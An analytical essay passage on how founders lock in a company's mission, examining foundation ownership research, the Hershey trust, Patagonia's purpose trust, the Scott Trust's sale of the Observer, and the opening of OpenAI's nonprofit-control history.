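Schröder and Thomsen argue mainly that the head start should have worn off, because the foundations in their sample had held their stakes for 44 years on average, and earlier research suggests that unusually high profits typically fade within about five. The companies that foundations had owned longest also performed best. But the researchers chose companies that foundations owned in 2020 and then collected their earlier results, so a foundation-owned company that had gone bankrupt or changed hands by 2010 would probably be missing. This could explain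 why the companies owned longest look best, since the weaker ones have had the most time to fail and drop out. The comparison group may omit failures too, though not necessarily at the same rate.

Selection can also make foundation-owned companies look better than they are. Foreign buyers often acquire successful Danish companies and take them off the stock exchange, while foundations usually refuse to sell, so the ordinary companies left for comparison may be weaker than average. A shortage of capital can also raise a company's average return while reducing its total profit. Suppose a company can borrow at 7% and has two equally large projects, one returning 20% and the other 10%. If it can raise only enough money for the first, its average return is 20% instead of 15%, but it earns less in total.

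A better test is to follow companies through a change of owner, which removes the effect of any lasting advantage they had before the switch. Thomsen's review describes a 2015 study in which he and Johan Kuhn compared companies that switched to foundation ownership with similar companies that did not. They found no significant effect on performance, which supports neither the prediction that foundation ownership would be disastrous nor the claim that it is superior. This is fairly encouraging for a founder who wants to protect a mission, because it suggests that the lock need not hurt performance much.

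Other results in the review are less favourable. Across all Danish foundation-owned companies from 2000 to 2012, sales grew by 4.8% a year, compared with 6.7% at other companies, and small foundation-owned companies were less profitable than other small companies. The economists Draheim and Franke found that German foundation-owned companies had a significantly lower return on shareholders' equity than matched companies. They later found, in *Foundation owned firms* (2017), that the German companies employed more people relative to their size, which may partly explain the lower return.

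The closest evidence of what happens without a successful founder comes from Danish savings banks. A 1988 law let them become companies controlled by new foundations. Only six of the 17 that converted survived to 2009, and critics partly blamed the failures on weak monitoring by the foundations. Hansmann and Thomsen, who left banks out of their sample mainly for accounting reasons, suggest that these foundations did badly because their directors had no admired founder to live up to. A simpler explanation, also plausible, is that the other foundations inherited better businesses.

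The evidence is also geographically limited. The United States has few foundation-owned companies to study because a 1969 tax law penalises private foundations that, together with related persons, hold more than 20% of a company's voting stock. Thomsen also warns in the review that foundation ownership needs a climate of good governance, which the Nordic countries have and others may lack.

Much of the research comes from Thomsen and his colleagues in Copenhagen. Nine funders supported the 2025 paper, including the Carlsberg, Lundbeck and William Demant foundations, all of which own large stakes in companies. Thomsen also acknowledges money from the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which funds his professorship, and the publisher of Sanders and Thomsen's *Enterprise Foundation Law in a Comparative Perspective* describes him as a consultant and practitioner as well as a researcher. These ties are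 a good reason for other researchers to replicate the work, but little reason to suspect the results, since the group has published several findings that its funders are unlikely to have welcomed.

### Hardly any study measures the mission

Nearly every measure described so far can improve or stay level while a company charges the people it serves much more. If a foundation controlled Tarnwater and its directors doubled the price of water tests, return on assets would rise, the risk of bankruptcy would fall, and the owner would stay the same, but the village clinics would pay twice as much. Block (2020) notes that research on foundation-owned companies has focused mostly on accounting performance.

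Employment is the closest thing to a social outcome that most studies measure, and the findings conflict. Thomsen's review reports that Danish foundation-owned companies pay well and dismiss fewer people, but the 2025 international paper found lower labour costs per employee. The same paper reports that foundation-owned companies kept more of their staff after the 2008 financial crisis. Taken literally, its estimate implies that their workforces nearly doubled relative to those of matched companies, which is hard to believe. The estimate is based on 197 observations and barely meets the loosest conventional threshold for statistical significance.

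Schröder and Thomsen looked at missions directly, but in a limited way. They collected 190 statements from company reports and websites and found that foundation-owned companies were more likely than others to declare a purpose beyond profit. Such statements can stay the same while a company's conduct changes. In earlier slides, they reported that foundation-owned companies scored about 10 points higher on environmental, social and governance ratings, and had lower carbon intensity and fewer employee injuries. If these findings hold up, they are real differences in behaviour, but the ratings apply the same standard to every company, so they can't show whether a newspaper kept its independence or a manufacturer kept its prices low.

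No published study appears to have directly tested whether foundation ownership keeps companies to their missions. To do so, researchers would need to define in advance what conduct would breach each company's stated purpose, then compare foundation-owned companies with ordinary ones that had made similar promises.

### The Hershey trustees try to sell

The averages also show little about what the stewards want. The Milton Hershey School Trust controls the Hershey Company, the American chocolate maker, for the benefit of a school that the company's founder set up for orphans. In July 2002 the trustees announced they would sell the controlling stake and diversify. The share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, sued to stop the sale because it would harm the local community, and a court granted a preliminary injunction. In September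 the trustees gave up, and the price fell to $65.

*Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) estimates that blocking Hershey's sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholder wealth, and treats this as evidence that the trust was a poor owner. Hansmann and Thomsen object that this is one episode at one company, and that Hershey's shares outperformed both its industry and the wider market over the surrounding four years. The estimate also can't show where the extra value would have come from. A buyer might have managed Hershey better, or might have saved money by closing local factories, the kind of harm the attorney general alleged.

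The trustees may not have been betraying their purpose, since they were responsible for a school and keeping most of its wealth in one chocolate company was risky. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* points out that Hershey had himself considered selling the company, and that he wanted his fortune to serve the orphans first. The attorney general argued that the public is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust. Philanthropy Roundtable, a group for donors, thinks this argument gets trust law backwards.

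The Hershey case shows that a public enforcer can stop stewards from selling, but may do so for his own reasons. An attorney general who was not running for election might have allowed the sale. The Novo Nordisk Foundation depends less on an enforcer's motives because its articles forbid the sale of its controlling shares, and the Danish authority's job is to apply those articles. A study of ownership stability would count Hershey as a success for 2002, since the trust still held control at the end of the year.

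## Patagonia: a purpose trust that holds the votes

In September 2022 Yvon Chouinard, the founder of the outdoor clothing company Patagonia, announced with his wife and their two adult children that they had given away the company, worth about $3 billion. The Patagonia Purpose Trust received all the voting stock, which makes up 2% of the shares. The Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that funds environmental work, received all the non-voting stock, the other 98%. The purpose trust has no beneficiaries, whereas the Hershey trustees had a reason to sell because the school they served would have received the proceeds.

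### The options the family turned down

Chouinard once told Charles Conn, a friend who later chaired Patagonia's board, that the company would have to shut down when Chouinard died because he trusted nobody else to run it. *How Patagonia founder Yvon Chouinard decided to give away his billions* (Gelles, 2025) describes how he changed his mind. Forbes put him on its list of billionaires in 2017, which infuriated him. In February 2021 he threatened to cold-call others on the list until one bought Patagonia.

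Selling Patagonia would have raised a great deal of money for the environment at once, but Chouinard (2022) wrote in *Earth is now our only shareholder* that he could not be sure a new owner would keep the company's values or its staff. He thought a stock market listing would be a disaster because even well-meaning public companies face pressure for short-term gains. He could also have left the shares to his children, but Fast Company Middle East's *Patagonia reinvents itself again* reports that he disliked any tie between his family and the company's wealth.

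Chouinard's advisers drew up a plan in the summer of 2021 but decided it wasn't good enough. Dan Mosley, a former Wall Street lawyer who advises rich families, suggested a purpose trust, which Americans had mostly used to care for pets and maintain graves.

### Where a dollar of profit goes

Patagonia had sales of $1.47 billion in the fiscal year that ended in April 2025, according to SGB Media. It gives 1% of sales, about $15 million that year, to grassroots environmental groups whether or not it makes a profit. After then paying its taxes and its costs, including staff bonuses, it keeps what it wants to reinvest or save for emergencies and pays the rest to Holdfast as a dividend.

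Holdfast is five trusts with a single trustee. Inside Philanthropy's *How the Head of Holdfast Collective Is Giving Away Patagonia's Profits* reports that the largest, Holdfast Trust, receives 77.7% of any dividend, and the other four share the rest. A committee at each trust chooses its grants. Chouinard wanted Holdfast to give away everything it receives each year and not build an endowment, so if the dividend falls, its grants will soon fall too.

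Holdfast can't insist on a dividend. Its executive director, Greg Curtis, calls the dividend discretionary, unlike the 1% of sales, and Holdfast has no vote to replace a board that keeps too much. As at Bosch, the recipient of the dividends depends on those who hold the votes. Fast Company Middle East suggested that "reinvesting in the business" could come to mean large raises for senior managers. The Purpose Trust could remove a chief executive who allowed this, even if the board would not.

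### How the charter could change

If Patagonia's managers wanted to halve the 1% pledge, which is in the charter, the board would have to propose an amendment and the Purpose Trust, the only voting shareholder, would have to approve it. The company says the trust's stock can never be sold, so no outsider could buy a majority of the votes. But the Chouinard family elects and oversees the trust's leadership, and family members also sit on the company's board. If the family favoured the cut, much the same people could propose and approve it.

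California law appears to let Holdfast block one kind of amendment. Patagonia is a California benefit corporation, the state's counterpart to a Delaware PBC, and giving up that status requires approval from two-thirds of every class of shares, including classes that normally have no vote, such as Holdfast's. Non-voting shareholders had a similar power in Delaware before 2020. But the family also guides Holdfast's work, so Holdfast is not an independent check on the family.

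### A trust that nobody benefits from

An ordinary trust has beneficiaries, a grantor who creates it and a trustee who manages its property, according to a Business Law Today primer on Delaware law (2019). Courts traditionally refused to uphold most purpose trusts because, without beneficiaries, nobody could hold the trustee to the terms. Charitable trusts were the main exception, since the attorney general could enforce them. A commentary on JD Supra still questions whether an arrangement without beneficiaries can be a true trust.

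Many American states have answered this objection by statute. The trust deed, which sets out the terms, names an enforcer who can sue the trustees without having any claim on the property. Tarnwater's founder could have put her voting shares in a purpose trust, written affordable prices into the deed and named the association of village clinics as enforcer. The clinics could then have sued trustees who voted for directors who planned to double the price, even though the clinics owned no shares.

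Older law also limited how long a purpose trust could last, because judges didn't want people to control property forever after they died. The usual limit was 21 years, and some states still have it. Under that limit, a trust created in 2022 would end in 2043, and the shares would normally go back to the Chouinards or their heirs. South Dakota Trust's *The Evolution of Purpose Trusts* says state limits range from 21 years to perpetuity. It lists Delaware, New Hampshire, South Dakota, Tennessee and Wyoming as states that allow purpose trusts for most lawful purposes.

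Patagonia's trust has an independent "Protector" who can monitor and enforce its purpose, according to Fast Company Middle East. South Dakota Trust uses "enforcer" for someone who can go to court and "protector" for someone who can modify the trust, so Patagonia's Protector may also be able to change the terms they are responsible for defending.

An enforcer may also neglect the job. Delaware partly addressed this in August 2025. Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative Update* (2025) explains that several of the state's trust statutes now treat enforcers as fiduciaries, who owe duties of loyalty and care. The change helps only trusts governed by Delaware law, and somebody still has to notice the neglect.

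### What outsiders can read

Patagonia does not appear to have published its trust deed. Chouinard's announcement calls the new ownership an "irrevocable commitment", which normally means the family can't take the shares back. But an irrevocable trust may still allow somebody to amend its terms, and without the deed outsiders can't tell who, if anyone, can amend this one.

Facebook also used a purpose trust, whose deed is public, to fund the Oversight Board that reviews its decisions about what users may post. An amendment published by the Oversight Board (2023) sets out how the trust's terms can be changed. The individual trustees can make changes they consider necessary or advisable to carry out the trust's purpose, but they need the consent of the corporate trustee and the settlor, the party that created the trust. The settlor is Facebook, now called Meta, so the company can veto changes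 to the trust that pays for its own oversight. The Chouinards may or may not have kept a similar power, and the same question arises for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is also a purpose trust.

Even the trustee's name may reveal little about who makes the decisions. The law firm Day Pitney describes "directed" purpose trusts, in which a trustee, typically an institution, owns the property but acts on instructions from advisers. The public tax returns of Holdfast's five trusts list only the institutional trustee, not its board or the committees that approve grants. When Inside Philanthropy asked Curtis why those names were private, he said they "don't have to be" public.

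Outsiders can check Patagonia's stated purpose in its charter, which is on file with the state of California, and can see what Holdfast spends. But they can't see the rules for choosing the trustees' successors, which will matter more than the stated purpose or Holdfast's spending once the founder is gone.

### Why Holdfast is not an ordinary charity

Chouinard could not have given Patagonia to a conventional American foundation and left his family in charge. Congress set the 20% limit on private foundations' voting stakes in 1969 because it suspected rich families of using foundations to keep control of their companies while avoiding tax. A foundation that receives more as a gift normally has five years to dispose of the excess. If it does not, it owes a tax of 10% of the excess holding's value, and eventually 200% if it still does not dispose of it.

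In 2018 Congress made an exception that lets a foundation own all of a company's voting stock if it did not buy any of its stake and the company pays the foundation its profits each year, after tax and a reasonable reserve. This allowed the Newman's Own foundation to keep the food company, which it would otherwise have had to sell. The donor and the donor's family may not work for the company or sit on its board, and a majority of the foundation's board must be independent of both the family and the company's management. To qualify, the Chouinards would have had to leave Patagonia's board.

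They gave the non-voting stock instead to 501(c)(4) organisations, which are nonprofits that promote social welfare and are named after the section of the tax code that covers them. The 1969 limit does not apply to these organisations. They can lobby freely, and they can support political candidates as long as politics is not their main activity. Fisher College of Business' *Patagonia founder gives company away to environmental trusts* (2022) cites lobbying as the difference from the Newman's Own Foundation. But donors do not get the income tax deduction they would get for giving to a charity.

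In *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, Eldar and Ørberg link the growth of nonprofit control in the United States to recent legal developments, probably including the 2018 exception. Stanley and Chouinard (2023) write in *The Future of the Responsible Company* that ownership by a nonprofit "wasn't possible until 2018". This is roughly true of private foundations, but the old limit had never covered the kind of nonprofit the family chose.

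### Who gained from the transfer

A week after the announcement, Fortune (2022) objected that the family had kept strong control and was giving away only the profits. That is accurate, and Patagonia's own account of the structure says so openly. The best defence is that somebody has to hold the votes, and people who have just given up $3 billion have shown that money is not their motive. This is persuasive about Yvon Chouinard, but less so about whoever controls the trust in 2060, because they will not have given up anything.

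Employees have no formal say in who that will be. Lu argues in *Set It in Stone* that steward-ownership gives people other than shareholders a direct role in decisions, and that Patagonia's trust can represent employees. Nothing Patagonia has published reserves a seat or a vote for them, though the trust may well listen to them. Other companies have done more. Lu cites 2022 research that found 32 American companies under some form of trust ownership, 22 of which had chosen trusts designed to benefit their employees.

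The tax criticism is weaker than it sounds. Inside Philanthropy reports that the family avoided up to $700 million in taxes and paid about $17.5 million. The larger figure is roughly the tax on a $3 billion capital gain at the top federal rate of 23.8%, but the family did not sell the company. A gift to an ordinary charity would have avoided the same tax and earned a deduction. The Race to the Bottom's *Patagonia Founder Preserving Company Values, Protecting Nature, and Setting Precedent* (2022) still lists immediate personal benefits for Chouinard among the results. If there is a case against the family, it is that they kept their influence over a $3 billion company without paying the tax due on a sale, which is close to what Congress objected to in 1969.

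Northeastern University reported experts' concern that Chouinard had exchanged a personal fortune for political power, which might help the environment but harm democracy. Only about $1 million of the $71 million that Holdfast awarded in its first year or so went to politics and lobbying. But the same tax rules apply to every cause, and Barre Seid, a conservative donor, had already given his $1.6 billion business to a political nonprofit. A founder could also use a purpose trust to commit a company to opposing the causes Patagonia campaigns for.

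### What Patagonia has done since 2022

Holdfast had received $180 million from Patagonia by November 2025, including $50 million soon after the transfer. That is a little under $60 million a year, well short of the company's original estimate of $100 million. Curtis called the estimate "a little bit aspirational". Holdfast had committed more than $142 million, according to Fortune (2025). Some of that money went toward a $60 million purchase of land beside the Okefenokee wildlife refuge in Georgia. Patagonia says Holdfast's quick donation encouraged other donors to join.

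The environmental results are less impressive. Patagonia's emissions rose 2% in the 2025 fiscal year and were about 19% above their 2017 level, according to Trellis' *Inside Patagonia's comprehensive plan to counter rising emissions* (2025). The company has promised to cut supply-chain emissions 55% below their 2017 level by 2030. If supply-chain emissions have risen in line with the total, Patagonia would have to cut them by more than 60% in five years to meet that target.

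| Goal | Result reported in November 2025 |
|---|---|
| No intentionally added "forever chemicals" | Met for new products from spring 2025 |
| 100% of materials from "preferred" sources | 84% |
| 50% of synthetic fabrics from secondary waste, such as old nets and textiles | 6% |
| Living wages in supplier factories | 39% of factories pay one |

Trellis observes that Patagonia gave itself a passing grade on preferred materials in its impact report although it missed the target. The report was otherwise fairly frank, and NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *What Patagonia's New Impact Report Can Teach Other Companies* (2025) welcomed it as a departure from the usual corporate self-congratulation. Patagonia (2025) says that as a private company it has never been required to report to stakeholders each year. California does require benefit corporations to publish an annual report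 on their public benefit, but they can leave out financial information. Patagonia has not committed to repeating the fuller version.

Unlike the 1% pledge, which Patagonia says it still pays, none of these targets is known to be in the charter or the trust deed. Emissions can rise without an amendment to either document, and managers can argue that a growing company has more profit to give to Holdfast. Chouinard's announcement acknowledged this tension between growth and environmental impact, but the structure leaves managers and trustees to resolve it.

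Jobs at Patagonia are no better protected than at Bosch. In June 2024 Patagonia told about 90 customer-service employees in the United States to move closer to one of seven cities or leave, and later that year it laid off about 1% of its workforce. These cuts were small, and Patagonia might have made them under family ownership too.

Patagonia has continued its activism under the trust. In July 2026 the Trump administration cut the Bears Ears National Monument in Utah by 91%, and Gellert (2026) announced in *We're Suing to Protect Public Lands* that Patagonia would challenge the cut in court. Singsit (2026) reported in *Patagonia joins ACT* that the company joined a coalition promoting living wages for garment workers in September. But Patagonia also sued over an earlier cut to Bears Ears in 2017, when the family still owned every share, so the new lawsuit is evidence of the company's character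 more than of the trust's effect.

Four years have shown that the money moves as promised, though in smaller amounts, and that a company can operate normally under this kind of ownership. It is still unclear whether the trust can hold managers to a purpose they would rather drop. The trust and the board have had no public dispute, and Chouinard, who was 87 when the 2025 report came out, still oversaw climate strategy with the chief executive, Ryan Gellert. A company usually follows its founder's wishes while he is there to express them, so the first real test will probably come when trustees he did not choose have to refuse something that Patagonia's managers want.

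## The Guardian: the Scott Trust since 1936

The Scott Trust, which owns the Guardian, is ninety years old, and people its founder never met have run it for decades. Patagonia's structure is four years old, and its founder still has a say in the company. The trust has changed its legal form twice without giving up its purpose. In 2025 it sold the Observer, a Sunday newspaper it had owned since 1993, despite strong opposition from journalists on both papers.

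### Two trusts and a company

C. P. Scott edited the Guardian, then called the Manchester Guardian, for 57 years and came to own it. He died in January 1932, and his son Edward, the new editor, drowned less than four months later. Edward's shares went to his brother John. Britain taxed estates heavily, so another death in the family might have forced a sale, and an outside buyer could have changed the paper's politics. In 1936 John Scott gave the shares to trustees, who were to run the paper "as nearly as may be upon the same principles" as before.

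By 1948 the tax law had changed, and the trust itself seemed likely to owe death duty, the tax it had been set up to avoid. Scott and his fellow trustees dissolved it and set up another with the same purpose. Scott also gave up his sole right to appoint trustees, who from then on chose their own successors. He died five months later. The tax authorities claimed death duty anyway, but dropped the claim after three years of legal argument.

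The second trust had to protect the Guardian "in perpetuity" but could not itself last forever. English law lets charitable trusts continue indefinitely but requires most others to end eventually, a limit that some American states have abolished for purpose trusts. Ponsford (2008), in *Guardian-owning Scott Trust to fold after 72 years*, quotes the trustees giving the trust's finite life as their main reason for replacing it with a limited company, which can last indefinitely. They also mentioned a hypothetical risk from future inheritance tax law.

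The Scott Trust has been a company rather than a trust since October 2008, when its nine trustees transferred their shares in Guardian Media Group, the operating business, to The Scott Trust Limited. The trustees became the new company's directors and held all of its shares. Companies House's *Filing history for THE SCOTT TRUST LIMITED* shows that its capital consisted of 1,000 shares with a face value of £250 each. The company may not pay dividends, and if it closes, its assets must go to a body with a similar purpose.

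On both occasions, the people bound by the lock replaced it with another that kept the purpose. No charity regulator supervised them, because the trust was not a charity. This record gives more reason for confidence in the trustees than in the documents, since people who could move a newspaper into a new legal structure might also have been able to choose one with a weaker purpose.

The trust also survived a serious disagreement within the family. In 1966 John Scott's son Laurence, who chaired the operating company, wanted to merge the loss-making Guardian with The Times. His cousin Richard Scott, who chaired the trust, and the editor, Alastair Hetherington, opposed the plan, and the merger did not happen.

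### Whether the purpose can be altered

In 2008 the trustees announced that the core purpose "cannot be altered or amended". British company law does not allow a restriction that absolute. Under section 22 of the Companies Act 2006, a company can entrench an article so that the usual 75% vote is not enough to change it, but the shareholders can still change it if they all agree, and a court with the necessary power can order a change.

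The claim may have been closer to the truth when the trustees made it. The older Act that still applied in October 2008 let a company's founding memorandum forbid changes to some of its own clauses. The new rules took effect a year later and treated such clauses in existing companies as entrenched articles. Parliament may therefore have loosened the lock without any action by the Guardian.

It is still a strong lock. If the directors hold all the shares, as they did in 2008, all of them would have to agree to rewrite the purpose. There were twelve in 2025, including a Guardian journalist and a member of the Scott family. But directors normally serve five years, with a possible second term, and the board chooses new ones, so a determined majority could wait for a dissenter to leave and appoint someone more likely to agree.

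A court is unlikely to make up for this. Judges can alter a company's articles only in certain proceedings, such as a shareholder's claim of unfair treatment, and the Guardian's readers and staff hold no shares in the Scott Trust. The trustees could have created an outside check by giving one share to an independent press-freedom charity, because unanimity would then have required the charity's consent.

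Companies House lists one version of the memorandum and articles filed on October 9, 2008, and another filed on February 20, 2009. The second filing suggests that the trustees did not regard the whole document as fixed. It does not show that the purpose changed, because companies refile their articles for many reasons, including minor corrections.

The governance framework of the Scott Trust (2025) quotes the company's purpose from its memorandum and articles. The company must "secure and preserve the financial position and editorial independence of the Guardian in perpetuity". As a subsidiary aim, it must promote press freedom and liberal journalism in Britain and elsewhere, but only as far as this is consistent with the first aim.

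According to the framework, the articles also require 75% of the directors to approve a disposal of "the whole or a significant part of the Guardian", a merger, a significant reorganisation or a material change to the paper's business model. This list is better than the American clauses that left out mergers or conversions. But nine directors out of twelve could still sell the newspaper without changing the written purpose, if they believed in good faith that the sale served the Guardian's independence. That is hard to imagine if the paper is healthy and the buyer is a press baron, but easier if the paper is running out of money and the buyer makes the right promises. A shareholder could ask a court to stop a sale that breached the articles, but the shareholders are probably the directors.

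### What the trust decides

The trust protects the paper's journalism mainly by choosing the editor-in-chief. It also sets her salary and can dismiss her if it thinks she is not achieving the trust's purpose. It asks each editor to continue "on the same lines and in the same spirit as heretofore" and lets her decide what to publish. Editors tend to stay for a long time; Alan Rusbridger held the post from 1995 to 2015.

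The trust can also appoint and remove the directors of Guardian Media Group, and it approves the group's three-year plan and annual budget. It leaves the daily running of the business to the group's board, which appoints the chief executive after consulting the trust's chair and the editor. The chief executive cannot dismiss the editor, even if an advertiser complains about a story.

The editor sits on the board that can dismiss her and takes part in choosing its chair, though the board meets without her at least once a year. Staff have a smaller role. When the board selects its journalist member, it takes account of an indicative vote by employees, which is more of a say than Patagonia has published for its own workers. But under the framework, this director does not represent the staff and must act in the trust's interests, and as one of twelve directors could not have stopped the sale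 of the Observer alone.

### Paying for independence

Unlike Bosch and Novo Nordisk, the Guardian often loses money by pursuing its purpose. Its website is free to read, and for much of the paper's history other businesses in the group covered its losses. The Manchester Evening News, which the company bought in 1924, did so for decades, followed by Auto Trader, a used-car listings business.

In 2010 Guardian Media Group sold the Manchester Evening News and its other regional papers to the publisher Trinity Mirror for about £45 million, most of it the value of being released from a printing contract. In 2014 it sold its remaining half of Auto Trader's parent company for about £600 million. The trust now has an endowment instead of profitable subsidiaries. This spreads its risks more widely, but the trust has little left to sell if the endowment runs down.

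The Scott Trust's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025) puts the endowment at £1,246 million in March 2025. The operating business had a cash outflow of £24.3 million that year, down from £36.5 million the year before. At that rate the endowment would last about 51 years even if its investments earned nothing, so the Scott Trust, unlike MPower, can afford to refuse a bad offer.

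The finances have improved since then. Revenue rose to a record £282 million in the year to March 2026, according to *Guardian grows revenue to record £282m boosted by US operation* (Ponsford, 2026). Online readers paid £126 million of that, 17% more than a year earlier, and most of the growth in total revenue came from the United States. The cash outflow fell again, and the endowment grew to £1.35 billion. Many paying readers could read the site for free, so the paper's independence, though it costs money, probably also brings some in.

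The same managers used to run the endowment and the newspaper business. Scott Trust Endowment (2025) explains that the endowment is now a separate subsidiary of the trust. Managers who want more money for the Guardian must ask the trust, which has to weigh this year's journalism against the paper's survival several decades from now.

### The sale of the Observer

The Observer, founded in 1791, is the world's oldest Sunday newspaper. In 2024 Tortoise Media, a start-up that made podcasts, newsletters and live events, offered to buy it from the Guardian. James Harding, a former editor of The Times, had launched Tortoise in 2019 with Matthew Barzun, a former American ambassador to London. The Guardian's *Tortoise Media reduces losses after cutting spending and staff* (2024) reported that Tortoise had lost £3.8 million before tax in 2023 on turnover of £6 million. The Observer brought in about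 £18 million a year from print alone, about three times Tortoise's turnover.

Journalists worried about their jobs and about who was financing the bid, and doubted that the promised investment of £5 million a year could support the Observer on its own. In September 2024 the joint union branch at the two papers passed a motion of no confidence in their owners. Press Gazette's *Carole Cadwalladr dropped by Tortoise ahead of Observer takeover* reports that 93% of union members voted for industrial action and that they struck for four days in all. The first strike, in early December, lasted 48 hours and involved more than 500 journalists, according to Reuters' *Guardian Media Group sells world's oldest Sunday paper amid staff strikes* (2024).

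The trust approved the sale in principle before the strike had ended. Ponsford reports in *Scott Trust approves sale of The Observer to Tortoise Media* that its board met at nine in the evening on the second day. The journalists' union called the timing "particularly shabby". The trust's chair, Ole Jacob Sunde, told staff that no credible alternative bid had emerged. Two anonymous approaches had come through lawyers without substantive details, and the businessman Dale Vince was interested only if the deal ran into trouble.

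Tortoise paid in cash and shares, and the parties did not disclose the price. ABC News' *World's oldest Sunday newspaper, the UK's Observer, sold* reports that the trust took a 9% stake in Tortoise and contributed £5 million to a £25 million investment. Tortoise agreed to pay Guardian Media Group for print, distribution and marketing services for five years. It also committed to a printed Sunday edition for the long term and promised to honour the Scott Trust's liberal values in its editorial code. The trust received a seat on both Tortoise's board and its editorial board.

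These terms give the Observer much weaker protection than the Guardian has. The trust's stake is too small to block a change to Tortoise's articles. Unless a private agreement gives the trust a veto, it can only argue against a change of direction at Tortoise.

### The Observer under Tortoise

The sale went through in April 2025, and many of the Observer's journalists did not go with the paper. Press Gazette reports that a third or more of the Observer's 70 editorial staff took redundancy or moved to the Guardian. *What happens when five seasoned journalists embrace the creator economy?* reports that around 60% took redundancy. Timing may explain part of the difference. A little over a third accepted the first redundancy offer, but The New World reported before the transfer that the offer had reopened twice and that fewer than half of the team were likely to move with the paper.

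Tortoise also did not keep Carole Cadwalladr, an investigative reporter who had campaigned publicly against the sale. Guardian managers had earlier warned her to "desist" from statements they thought disparaged the business, which was awkward for a company whose owner exists partly to promote press freedom. Five journalists from the Observer's New Review supplement started a publication called The Nerve, which gained 5,000 paying subscribers in its first year (Tobitt, 2026, *The Nerve reaches 5,000 paying subscribers in first year*).

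The Observer has not collapsed, as some of its staff had feared it would. It has its own website for the first time, and MediaCat's article *The Observer* describes an early success with an investigation into alleged fabrications in the bestselling memoir *The Salt Path*. Digital subscriptions went on sale in November 2025. At the end of that year, its co-chief executive, Richard Furness, told Press Gazette that its audience and market share were growing, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. The paper is still spending its investors' money, and a better test will come around 2030, when its commercial agreement with the Guardian ends.

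### Betrayal or a faithful reading

The union's motion called the proposed sale a "betrayal of the Scott Trust's commitment to The Observer", and about 80 cultural figures signed a letter calling it a betrayal of liberal journalism. The strongest evidence for their view dates from the paper's purchase in 1993. Hugo Young, then the trust's chair, promised that "the trust safeguards will be fully extended to The Observer". Guardian Media Group's annual report for that year described the Observer as a "natural stablemate" and its integration into the group as a way to protect its long-term future. Rusbridger, a former editor and former member of the trust, said in 2024 that the subsidiary purpose of promoting liberal journalism was "code for The Observer".

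The trust's defenders can point to its purpose, which in the 1992 wording was to secure the independence of the Guardian and mentioned no other paper. Ponsford, in *Observer falls outside Scott Trust's 'core responsibilities', minutes from 1993 suggest*, describes notes of a trust meeting held in the year of the purchase. According to the notes, Young thought the Observer "couldn't be viewed in the same light as The Guardian". Another trustee, Jonathan Scott, said it fell outside the trust's core responsibilities and that efforts to make it profitable should not harm the Guardian. Managers say Young's public promise concerned only the Observer's editorial independence.

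The defenders are right about the text. When the trustees drew up the new company's constitution in 2008, they had owned the Observer for fifteen years and could have added its name. Rusbridger became a director of the company that October. If he and his colleagues meant the subsidiary purpose to protect the Observer, their wording was oddly indirect.

But the text did not require a sale either. The core purpose overrides the subsidiary one only where the two conflict, and a trust with more than £1.2 billion could probably have kept the Observer without endangering the Guardian. Sunde argued that the two papers needed different things and that new investors would do more for the Observer than the trust would. This is a reasonable business judgment, and the subsidiary purpose allows it, because that purpose commits the trust to the cause of liberal journalism rather than to owning any particular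 newspaper.

The journalists' complaint about 1993 is harder to dismiss. Most people would have understood the promise that the trust's safeguards would be "fully extended" to the Observer to include protection from a sale. According to the minutes, trustees privately took a narrower view. Yet neither the promise nor the reservation was in the articles. Even if the subsidiary purpose had named their paper, the journalists could not have enforced it in court, because they were not shareholders. They could only strike, and the trust approved the sale before they had returned to work.

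A mission lock protects only what its wording covers, and a founder can name only what exists when she writes it. The Observer, for example, joined the group 57 years after John Scott set up his trust. If Tarnwater's purpose clause covers water tests and the company later buys a maker of cheap water filters, a future owner can sell the filter business without changing the clause. The founder could instead write "any product that village clinics rely on", but broader wording would also make it harder to give up a failing product to save the others. If the Scott Trust had been required to keep every newspaper it owned, it would have had to support the Manchester Evening News and the other regional papers through the decline of print, using money that now protects the Guardian.

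## OpenAI: a nonprofit in control of a public benefit corporation

Like the Scott Trust, OpenAI began with a purpose and no private owners. But it had no endowment or used-car listings business to fund it, and developing advanced AI costs far more than publishing a newspaper. Its nonprofit parent has had to bargain with investors and employees. In 2019 it sold investors a limited claim on future profits. In 2023 it dismissed its chief executive and had to take him back, and in 2024 it planned to give up control of the business. It still has control, in a narrower form, largely because two state attorneys general intervened.

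### From a nonprofit to a capped-profit company

OpenAI's founders, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, incorporated it in Delaware in December 2015. The certificate of incorporation, which OpenAI (2017) filed with California's charity regulator, set up a non-stock corporation, which has no shareholders to elect directors or receive dividends. The corporation's purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology for the public's benefit and not for anyone's private gain. The present wording, adopted later, is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", as quoted in *An Open Letter* by Not For Private Gain, a campaign by legal advocates and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

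In 2018 the organisation published the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles and not a charter in the legal sense. In it OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The aim was to avoid a late race that left no time for safety precautions. OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival met the description, and the promise was not in the certificate of incorporation.

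In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to pay for computing and staff. Investors could earn only a fixed multiple of what they put in, 100 times for the first round, and everything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit managed the subsidiary, whose operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit. OpenAI also reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft, its largest investor, had no rights to it. On paper this was a strong lock, because investors could not vote the nonprofit out and the caps limited what they could gain if the nonprofit abandoned its mission.

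### The board dismisses Altman and takes him back

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Investors had no vote. Four days later he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes an employee revolt and huge pressure from investors.

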